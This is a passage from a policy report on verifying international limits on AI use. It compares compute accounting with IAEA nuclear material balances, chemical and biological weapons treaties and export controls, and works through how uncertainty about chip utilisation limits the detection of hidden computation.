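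Large clusters of chips are easy to see, but their purpose is hard to determine because the same cluster can serve both a hospital and an army. An agreement that allowed only civilian use would therefore fall in the dead zone. A limit on the number of chips or on total compute would be different, because the verifier would need to find the clusters and measure their capacity, but not know what they were used for. Integration would still be high, since a visitor to a data centre might learn about its customers, their data and the models they run. Such a limit therefore resembles the limits on warships, where states avoided inspections or tightly restricted them. The comparison is imperfect because a cluster, unlike a battleship, could be divided among many ordinary buildings, which would make it harder to find.

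Model files are the hardest of these objects to limit, and they fall deep in the dead zone. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The file looks the same whether a bank or an intelligence agency owns it, and either can use it without conversion. Inspection is also unusually risky, because an inspector who copied the file would then have the capability itself.

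Some military applications are easier to limit than others, depending on the equipment and the rule. Large uncrewed combat aircraft have a distinctive shape, so states could count them much as they have counted crewed ones. Small drones have been in the dead zone since about 2006, according to Vaynman and Volpe, because commercial and military models look alike and have many uses. A rule that a person must approve every strike is harder to check on aircraft of any size, because the approval happens in software and in the control room. Dasdan notes that checking it would mean inspecting targeting code, which would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

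A narrow role doesn't guarantee safe inspections either. Suppose two nuclear powers agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. This application has only one use, so its integration is low, but the computers involved sit among some of a state's most closely guarded secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the maximum level of openness would be close to zero.

### The dispute over inseparable uses

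Dasdan argues that AI is harder to limit than any weapon that states have controlled before. He compares it with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions:

- strategic value
- how far military and civilian uses can be separated
- ease of verification
- damage to the reputation of states that pursue it
- barriers to entry
- availability of substitutes
- time to build institutions
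- whether economic and military motives push the same way

AI rates worst on all eight. Dasdan considers it decisive that military and civilian AI can't be separated. The same models, training methods and hardware serve both, so he concludes that a government could stop military AI only by also stopping AI's economic uses, at ruinous cost. His article is a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, and supports most of the eight ratings with only a few sentences each.

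Dasdan rates nuclear technology as partly separable because power stations use uranium that is less enriched than the uranium in bombs. But Vaynman and Volpe rate its civilian and military uses as hard to distinguish, and they cite American officials from the 1950s and 1960s who complained that the two kinds of programme looked the same until a late stage. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states have already verified limits on a technology whose uses were hard to separate. Low integration made this possible by keeping inspections from revealing too much else.

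Vaynman and Volpe are nevertheless pessimistic about AI, because they expect it to be highly integrated and assume that an inspector would need access to the inner workings of AI systems. They suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, by agreeing on what nobody may do with AI and then watching for the effects. They acknowledge that a response would then come only after the damage. After a covert cyberattack, the victim would also have to establish who was behind it.

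Dasdan also assumes that verification means examining software, which is easy to copy and hide. He accepts that specialised chips are easier to detect and have few other uses, but expects limits on them to become less effective as algorithms improve. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched leading reasoning models with far less training compute. This is a serious objection to a fixed limit on compute, but a weaker one to checking how much compute a state has used, because that figure stays correct even when better algorithms get more from each operation.

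Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, agree that a complete ban on military AI is unworkable, but they think states could still prohibit some applications. They name three ways to check compliance: intrusive inspections, restrictions on computing hardware, and rules about features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size or payload.

They assume that governments are willing to give something up. They observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which is why states have outlawed chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones. For rivals to limit an AI application, it would therefore have to look dangerous to both sides and not very useful to either. The parties would also need a clear rule that they can obey without accidental breaches, a way to check each other, and preferably few other countries whose consent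 they need. An accidental breach can end mutual restraint. Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War until German crews strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Autonomous weapons could similarly breach an agreement by doing something that no commander ordered.

According to Lamberth and Scharre, complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow some uses. The Americans and Soviets kept to complicated numerical limits, but they were only two parties, and the limits covered what each side built in peacetime. A ceiling on compute would be a numerical limit of that sort.

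Dasdan's argument about ruinous cost applies to stopping AI, but a ceiling could limit AI without stopping it. A ceiling may also be easier to verify than a ban. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters less to a rival that already has a hundred.

A ceiling on all computing would still constrain hospitals and banks along with armies. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell lorries from military vehicles. The ban would have made verification much easier but deprived the civilian economy of vehicles, and their model leaves out deals of this kind. Negotiators could set a computing ceiling that is less drastic than a ban, but a higher ceiling would leave room for more military work as well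 as more civilian work.

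## How did earlier regimes verify dual-use materials?

Inspectors have counted uranium and plutonium for longer than any other dual-use material. States can use either to fuel power stations or to make bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons promised never to build any and agreed to let inspectors check its nuclear material. The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and cannot punish violators. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's board can refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions.

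*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors track material because getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon. Designing and assembling the bomb is comparatively simple. Both metals are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Inspectors can therefore check whether all of a government's material is where it should be without having to work out what the government intends.

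### The material balance

A state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, the layout of each building and the amounts inside. Each facility consists of one or more accounting areas, in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves and stays. The operator records every transfer and, typically once a year, measures all the material on hand. Inspectors repeat some of these measurements and compare the books with the stock. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

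$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Receipts here include any plutonium that a reactor has produced since the last count, and shipments include measured waste and losses to radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 485 kg and measures 112 kg at the end. According to its books it should have 115 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

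Whether those 3 kg are alarming depends on the form of the material. Reactor fuel comes in rods and assemblies that inspectors can count, so the balance should be zero, and any other result means a mistake in the books or a missing item. Powders and liquids stick to equipment, and nobody can measure them perfectly, so the agency expects a nonzero balance at a plant that handles material in bulk. The balance can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

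Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating every count. Inspectors put a tamper-indicating seal on a container, or point a camera at a storage pool, before they leave. If the seal is intact and the recording shows that nobody touched the material, they can rely on the earlier count. The agency also protects its equipment, because an operator could otherwise replace a seal or feed a camera false pictures.

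A state could also cheat by borrowing material from another plant to fill a gap during an inspection, replacing missing fuel with dummies, or exaggerating the amount that went into waste. Inspectors choose items at random, measure their weight and radiation, and send samples to laboratories. The agency also compares what one facility or country says it shipped with what the other says it received, so a false entry about a shipment has to match the other party's records to escape notice.

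Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because it commits the state to details they can check. In Baker's example, a government reports its missiles base by base. A visit to one base can expose a false report, whereas checking a national total would require knowledge of many bases. Syria told the agency that it had bought a large amount of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation rooms in hospitals. The shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration, and the discrepancy became part of the evidence that Syria had been building a secret reactor.

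### How much matters, and how soon

The agency's basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, and these estimates guide how quickly inspectors should detect a theft. The IAEA set out the following goals in its 2001 glossary, for states where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity:

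| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

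Breakout time is the time a violator needs to reach a dangerous result once it starts cheating. The manufacturing times in the table are only part of it, since they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, a state with plutonium metal could finish the parts in less time than the one-month goal allows. Baker notes a related criticism, that modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those in use when the agency set its goals.

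For its most sensitive accounts, the agency aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting a missing significant quantity. It usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm.

### One percent of a large number

These targets are hard to meet at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel and separate the plutonium. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 7,500 kg of plutonium. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how large a loss inspectors could detect at a plant of this size. Lyman (2005) revisits the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The agency expected an error of about 1 percent in the plant's plutonium balance, which for 7,500 kg is 75 kg, or more than nine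 significant quantities.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. They need an alarm level that an honest plant would rarely reach. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 75 kg, a 5 percent false-alarm rate puts this level at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 123 kg. A real loss of 123 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the measurement is as likely to come out low as high. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. With $\delta$ as the relative error and $A$ as the amount processed between two stock counts, the smallest reliably detectable loss is

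$$E = 3.29 \times \delta \times A = 3.29 \times 0.01 \times 7{,}480 \text{ kg} \approx 246 \text{ kg}$$

This is more than 30 significant quantities. If somebody took 8 kg over the year, the probability of an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody took anything.

At a small plant that handles 240 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors could detect a loss of 8 kg with a measurement error of 1 percent. At Rokkasho, they would need an error of about 0.03 percent to detect the same loss. A bomb needs the same amount of plutonium whatever the plant's size, but the error in kilograms grows with the throughput. A count of AI use would have the same weakness if the permitted total were far larger than the amount that could do serious harm.

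More frequent stock counts make $A$ smaller. Miller found that weekly counts could reveal a sudden theft of 8 kg. This is consistent with the formula, because about 144 kg passes through the plant in a week and 3.29 percent of that is less than 5 kg. But a full count at a large plant takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this delay by estimating what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs, so its accuracy is limited by those estimates.

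Slow theft is harder to detect, since a thief could reach 8 kg in a year by taking about 150 grams a week. Adding up the weekly balances helps if the measurement errors are random, because high and low readings partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct for an instrument that always reads 1 percent too high.

Working plants have had large discrepancies. At a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, plutonium powder built up in the equipment until about 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator could measure the powder in place only to within about 15 percent, so the agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and remove the powder. The operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. More than two years later, it reported that less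 than 10 kg was still unaccounted for.

At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accounts gave a warning before the safety instruments did, but confirming the leak took another month. Lyman does not report a theft in either case. Discrepancies with innocent explanations make it harder to know when a new one justifies an accusation. Lyman criticises the agency for leaving some discrepancies unresolved for years.

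### The agency's reply

The agency and several governments answered that accounts are only one of several protections. Japan paid for a forum called LASCAR, where experts from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States met over four years with the agency and Euratom, the European inspectorate. *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum* reports that they found a wide range of techniques for safeguarding large reprocessing plants effectively. Some of these governments were running or planning such plants, so they had an interest in that finding.

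*Safeguarding reprocessing plants* describes the combination of measures. Inspectors verify the plant's design to make sure it has no hidden pipes or exits. Seals, cameras and other instruments monitor for unexpected movements of material, and near-real-time accountancy supplements the conventional balance. A thief then has to hide the loss within the measurement error and also get the plutonium out of the plant without anyone or anything recording it.

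This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim. The agency can calculate the chance that its accounts will reveal a missing 8 kg, but it is much harder to calculate the chance that a camera or a check of the plant's design will reveal an attempt to remove it. New technology can also make inspection harder. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling, which protect workers from radiation, may put nuclear material further out of inspectors' reach.

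Lyman doubted that the combined measures could meet the agency's goals at Rokkasho. The team that developed them thought their success depended most on full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator. Lyman objected that hostile governments, which inspectors worry about most, would not cooperate in this way.

He also cites the agency's expected error for reprocessing plants, still 1 percent in 2001, as a sign that measurements had barely improved. This evidence is weaker, because the same figure appears in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, which explains that these values date from the 1970s and represent what plants can achieve in normal operation. That makes them a poor guide to the best modern instruments. But even if better instruments cut the error to 0.3 percent, the smallest reliably detectable loss at Rokkasho would be about 74 kg.

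### Iraq and undeclared sites

Even perfect accounts miss material that a state does not declare. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites while it worked on a bomb at secret facilities. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, when they received much wider powers. Baker reports that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons.

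The agency had mainly checked whether declarations were correct, meaning that the declared material was present. Iraq showed that the agency also had to check whether they were complete. In 1993 the agency began a reform programme, which led in 1997 to a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that adopt the protocol report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for traces of nuclear material that the declaration doesn't explain.

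The protocol is voluntary, so the agency's conclusions vary by country. In its evaluation for 2021, summarised by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. For another 60 countries, it had not finished evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. A further 45 had comprehensive safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. For both groups, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

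Finding secret sites still depends heavily on outside information. Inspectors receive tips from national intelligence agencies, which share what they choose. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Wasil and colleagues recount that inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then confirmed violations. The dispute continued after the discovery. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in a 2015 deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018, even though the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying.

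Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of nuclear verification, which combines comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol. The earlier, weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though others exposed those programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. This record is encouraging, but it contains only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and it would omit any undiscovered violations.

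### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to deal with a much larger civilian industry. Many ordinary chemicals can poison people or serve as ingredients for weapons, and factories use some of them by the thousand tonnes. The convention therefore lists chemicals in three schedules, according to their danger and commercial use, and sets different thresholds for each:

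| Schedule | Examples | Yearly amount that a plant must declare | Yearly amount that makes a plant liable to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas | More than 100 g for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
| 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also useful in inks | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
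| 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. For Schedule 2 chemicals, plants report how much they produce, process and consume. This reporting is a close precedent for declaring AI use, since a government has to disclose what its industry did with a dual-use material and not just how much it owns.

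The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took the IAEA as its model but does not try to account for every kilogram of chemicals in a country. Its inspectors check that activity at a plant matches the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. Plants below the thresholds are not routinely inspected. The schedules leave out chlorine because countries use so much of it in water treatment and industry.

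Syria's use of chlorine as a weapon showed how much this gap matters. The convention still prohibited the attacks, because it bans any toxic chemical used to cause harm, whether or not it appears on a schedule. Routine counts measure amounts, which don't reveal purpose, so investigators had to establish the violation from the attacks themselves. Wasil and colleagues report that Syria lost some of its rights under the convention after using chemical weapons and failing to comply with inspections.

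The convention also has a procedure called managed access, which protects secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. During an inspection, the host can cover equipment, switch off computer screens and remove confidential papers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, and let inspectors search a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance in another way. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, managed access lets a verifier learn more about cheating without learning as much about everything else.

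Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever asked for one. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent even if it had moved the evidence before they arrived. The power may still discourage cheating, but nobody knows how well an inspection would work in a real dispute.

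### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors exposed the programme, which the convention's own procedures had failed to detect.

Governments later considered adding inspections. In 1992 and 1993, an expert group called VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, including satellite pictures, audits and laboratory samples, and found some of them useful. Negotiators then worked for years on a protocol that included declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks ended without an agreement. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters and would put security and business secrets at risk.

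Biological agents were harder to account for than nuclear material because bacteria multiply. Nuclear accounts work because plutonium does not appear on its own, and operators can calculate how much a reactor produces. A milligram of bacteria that doubles every hour would grow into about a kilogram after 20 hours if it had enough food and space. A state could destroy its whole stock before an inspection, keep one vial in a freezer and regrow the rest later. Inspectors would therefore learn very little from the opening and closing stocks about what the state could do a week later.

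Counting equipment would not solve this problem either. Large fermenters are easier to find than vials, but companies use the same fermenters for vaccines and food ingredients. An inspector would have to know what was growing inside, which is often a trade secret. Treaty members could still investigate suspicious outbreaks or compare a laboratory's work with its declared purpose. Those checks can provide evidence of a forbidden activity, but they cannot confirm that a total is within a permitted limit.

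### Export controls

Export controls restrict who can buy a technology, usually without checking everything the buyer later does with it. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee that aimed to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Each member could veto sales of the most sensitive goods. But the committee had no inspectors in the Soviet Union and relied on its members to examine sales honestly.

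In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and control equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The export papers described less capable machines. The sale became known only after a trading company's employee reported it, and by then the Soviet Union had the equipment.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and has a weaker structure. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the lists need consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. Some governments visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be, but Wassenaar itself keeps no international accounts of those goods and has no inspectors to verify how people use them.

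Nuclear trade shows how export controls and accounting can work together. Supplier countries maintain a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that they export only if the nuclear material involved is under IAEA safeguards. The agency can also compare the seller's report with the buyer's declaration. Licences for AI chips could likewise give a verifier a starting inventory if sellers kept good records and governments shared them, but licences alone would not show how much work the chips did.

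### What made counting work

Nuclear accountancy had several advantages, and AI has only some of them. The physical chips and the model files also have to be compared separately:

| Useful feature | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Model files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult to produce | Yes | Yes, for advanced chips | Costly to create, cheap to copy |
| Amount changes in predictable ways | Yes | Yes, through purchases, transfers and breakdowns | No |
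| Physical signs that inspectors can look for | Radiation and special facilities | Buildings, power and cooling for large clusters | Almost none |
| Agreed dangerous amount | Yes | No | No |
| Time to change use | Days to months | Minutes | Minutes |
| Inspections reveal few other secrets | Usually | Often not | Often not |

Chips are therefore much better candidates for counting than models. An inspector could record their serial numbers and apply seals, much as the IAEA does with fuel assemblies. A model file is closer to a biological agent, because destroying all but one copy hardly reduces what its owner can do. Unused compute can't be stored, so a balance would have to compare the amount of computation the chips could have performed with the amount their owner reports.

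The largest gap is that AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity used in nuclear safeguards. Eight kilograms of plutonium means roughly the same thing in every country, while the results of a given number of computing operations vary far more. Negotiators could still agree on a number, but they would need to revise it as algorithms improve. Wasil and colleagues note that earlier treaties had to cope with new weapons and advances in biology, and they recommend that an AI agreement have its own technical experts to follow such changes.

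Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties in verifying rules for training large models would be no worse than those that nuclear verifiers have managed. For example, companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of nuclear missile bases. He also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than that of nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA had about $150 million in 2022.

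Before Baker's approach can work, chips need affordable mechanisms that can verify their use without revealing private data, and inspectors need a secure way to check that nobody has tampered with them. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand later. Nuclear verification grew this way, from research reactors to all of a state's declared nuclear facilities and then to the search for undeclared ones. But Baker considers training on thousands of specialised chips, which is easier to isolate than everyday use spread across many customers, so his conclusion may not extend to counting everything a country does with AI.

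Wasil and colleagues conclude from their cases that verification is essential, and contrast the inspections of the IAEA and OPCW with the failures of the Biological Weapons Convention. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because the treaties also cover very different materials. Inspections might have strengthened the biological convention, but microbes would still have been harder to count than plutonium. The comparison is more useful for thinking about incentives. The IAEA and OPCW help members use nuclear energy and chemistry peacefully, and an AI agreement could similarly offer useful AI applications to countries that accept inspections.

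The nuclear precedent is also weaker for the countries that matter most in AI. The United States and China are both recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for these two countries, and for France, Russia and the United Kingdom, covered only selected facilities. States without nuclear weapons can also withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military uses such as submarine reactors. If an AI agreement had a similar military exception, states could use it to hide much of the compute that their rivals care about.

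Treaties between Washington and Moscow were closer to agreements between equals. They allowed each side to inspect the other's missiles and, for a time, to watch certain factory gates around the clock. But Russia stopped inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model for dual-use industry, because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it and have agreed to routine inspections of their commercial chemical plants.

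## What amount of AI use could be counted?

A count of chips sets a ceiling on how much AI work their owner can do, but it doesn't show how much of that work took place. Negotiators could instead count the electricity the chips draw, the operations they perform to train or run models, or the finished jobs of a sensitive kind, such as searches for software flaws. In general, the closer a measure comes to the sensitive jobs, the harder it is to check:

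| Measure | What it reveals | How easily a verifier could check it | How closely it tracks capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | The most work the owner could do | Fairly easily, if no chips are missing from the inventory | Loosely, since chips can stand idle or run old models |
| Electricity | Whether a data centre is busy | Easily, with meters | Very loosely |
| Training operations | The scale of model development | With difficulty, from records of each training run | Fairly well for models of the same period |
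| Inference operations or tokens | The amount of work that finished models did | With difficulty, because the work is varied and private | Well for one model, poorly between models |
| Completed sensitive tasks | Capability consumption itself | Hardest, because somebody has to examine the work | Best, though the purpose may remain unclear |

A limit on ownership is the simplest rule to verify because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the verifier only has to rule out undeclared clusters. But such a limit counts an idle data centre the same as a busy one. It also misses rented capacity, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent computing in other countries to get round controls on hardware.

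Governments have already used training operations as a threshold. A US executive order temporarily required developers to report any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. But training operations don't measure how much a model is later used. That use can be counted in inference operations or tokens. Tokens more closely reflect the work a model does and already appear on customers' bills, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Operations are therefore the better unit for comparing declared use with what the chips could have done.

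Counting completed tasks requires sorting the work into categories. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests using software to label the jobs sent to a computing cluster and the logs of chats and AI agents. The paper deals with research inside AI companies, which may define their categories differently. It rates even the totals for each activity as highly sensitive because they show competitors a firm's resources and research productivity. In 2024, many leading developers stopped publishing how much compute they used for their models' initial training. A government would presumably guard a record of its searches for software flaws even more closely.

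Sorting by purpose has the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to track each country's compute for military AI the way inspectors track nuclear material. The verifier would first have to separate military from civilian computing, a step that counting all computing avoids.

### Compute, electricity and algorithms

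In an appendix on other things a verifier might count, Baker and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. They rate each resource on how specialised it is for large-scale AI, because tracking a specialised resource exposes fewer unrelated activities, and on how much physical space it takes up, because a bulky resource is harder to hide.

High-end AI chips are relatively hard to hide and relatively specific to large-scale AI. Electricity use is also hard to hide, but factories and homes use electricity too. Algorithms for large-scale AI are specialised, but a copy fits on a small drive. Datasets are just as easy to hide, and smaller projects use similar ones. Researchers are more visible than files, though they don't spend all their time on large models and other people can learn their skills. Cooling water has so many other uses that counting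 it would reveal little about AI.

The ratings are brief verbal judgements, and chips rate highest mainly because each alternative has an obvious weakness. Sastry and colleagues also favour chips because a supplier can deny someone access to a chip much more easily than to an algorithm, and because few companies can make advanced chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Its sales records could give a verifier an independent figure for how many chips exist.

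Measuring electricity use remains a useful cross-check, but it can't replace a count of operations, because the energy per operation depends on the type of number, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter alone limits hidden computation only weakly.

### The balance

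Compute accounting means checking that declared uses add up to all that the known chips could have done. It resembles the material balance for plutonium, with time on the chips in place of kilograms:

$$\text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time} = \text{declared uses} + \text{unexplained remainder}$$

The verifier estimates all the work done using the chips' utilisation, which is the share of their peak speed that they achieve. The inspected party declares its uses, and the verifier has to confirm them separately, for example by re-execution, which means repeating a sample of the work on trusted machines. Whatever is left after subtracting the declared uses from the estimate could be hidden work, an error in the estimate, or both.

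Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation, they perform

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

If the declared uses account for 97 percent of this, the unexplained remainder is 3 percent, or about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token, so the remainder would in principle be enough for

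$$\frac{9.3 \times 10^{24}}{2 \times 10^{11}} \approx 47 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack, so 47 trillion tokens would cover about 470,000 attempts. This estimate is based on the hidden work also running at 40 percent utilisation. Generating text is often much less efficient, and at 10 percent utilisation the same chip time would produce about 12 trillion tokens, enough for about 120,000 attempts.

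How serious a 3 percent remainder is depends on what the agreement limits. Over 90 days, the remainder is less than a tenth of the $10^{26}$ operations that triggered reporting under the American order, so a company could not hide a training run of that size in it, but it could easily hide a programme of cyberattacks. The remainder equals 3,000 chips working full time for three months, which is near the bottom of what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use.

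Cloud companies could produce part of such a balance from their ordinary records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a scheme for American export controls in which a provider would calculate each customer's compute with the same multiplication and compare the result with the chip-hours billed. The provider would report the totals twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. Because a customer could divide its work among several providers, the providers would also need to share information. This cross-check would not cover a company or army that runs its own chips, since there would be no bills to compare, yet a rival might most want to check that use.

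### Uncertainty about utilisation

An inspector can count chips, and a clock gives the time. Utilisation is much less certain. Baker and colleagues report values from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the software. In the example, the declared uses come to about $3.0 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If the verifier assumes a different utilisation and nothing else changes, the remainder changes a great deal:

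| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total operations | Unexplained remainder | Tokens it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $-3.0 \times 10^{25}$ | None |
| 38.8% | $3.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 0 | None |
| 40% | $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 47 trillion |
| 45% | $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 240 trillion |
| 50% | $3.9 \times 10^{26}$ | $8.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 440 trillion |

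An error of 1.2 percentage points is enough to produce the whole remainder or erase it. At 35 percent, the remainder is negative, which would mean the company had done more work than its chips could do.

The detection formula from the Rokkasho plutonium plant implies that a verifier can reliably detect a diversion only if it is at least 3.29 times the standard error. To detect a diversion of 3 percent, the verifier would need a standard error of about 0.9 percent of the total, or a little over a third of a percentage point of utilisation. The formula assumes that errors are random, but an operator can deliberately make its software faster than the verifier expects.

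Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. In one, the verifier counts the hours that chips were active and estimates how many of them the declared work would have taken if run efficiently. The assumed efficiency has to be high. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the operator secretly reaches 50 percent, the operator can finish the declared work in 80 percent of the time and use the rest, the equivalent of 20,000 chips, for something else. But if the verifier assumes 50 percent and an honest operator reaches only 40 percent, a fifth of the honest operator's chip-hours will look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest helping inefficient operators improve their software, perhaps for a fee, since greater efficiency would save the operators money. The possible gains are fairly small in training, where about 50 percent is already common, but efficiency varies more in inference.

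Another way is to estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power draw. Training complicates this because chips often repeat a calculation when that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory. The hardware then performs more operations than the model needs, and a dishonest operator could pass off hidden work as repetition. The agreement could cap the ratio of operations performed to operations needed, although banning repetition would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repetition, so this approach suits it better.

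The verifier could also learn what pattern of power use or data traffic each declared job should produce, and check how many chip-hours match. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might find a way to do the job faster while imitating the expected pattern. Measurements may also fit more than one explanation. Suppose the readings from one server are consistent with 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and those from another with 200 units of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare the 100-unit job on each server after secretly doing the 200-unit jobs. Baker and colleagues would prevent this by accepting only combinations of jobs that use the servers efficiently. (The devices that would collect such data belong to a later section.)

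Even a chip's peak speed depends on the type of number it processes. Nvidia's A100 can perform 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers with its general-purpose circuits, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. An operator who declares 16-bit work and secretly uses 8-bit integers can do twice as many operations in the same time. A treaty would have to specify which operations it counts and how to convert between types.

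### How success grows with tokens

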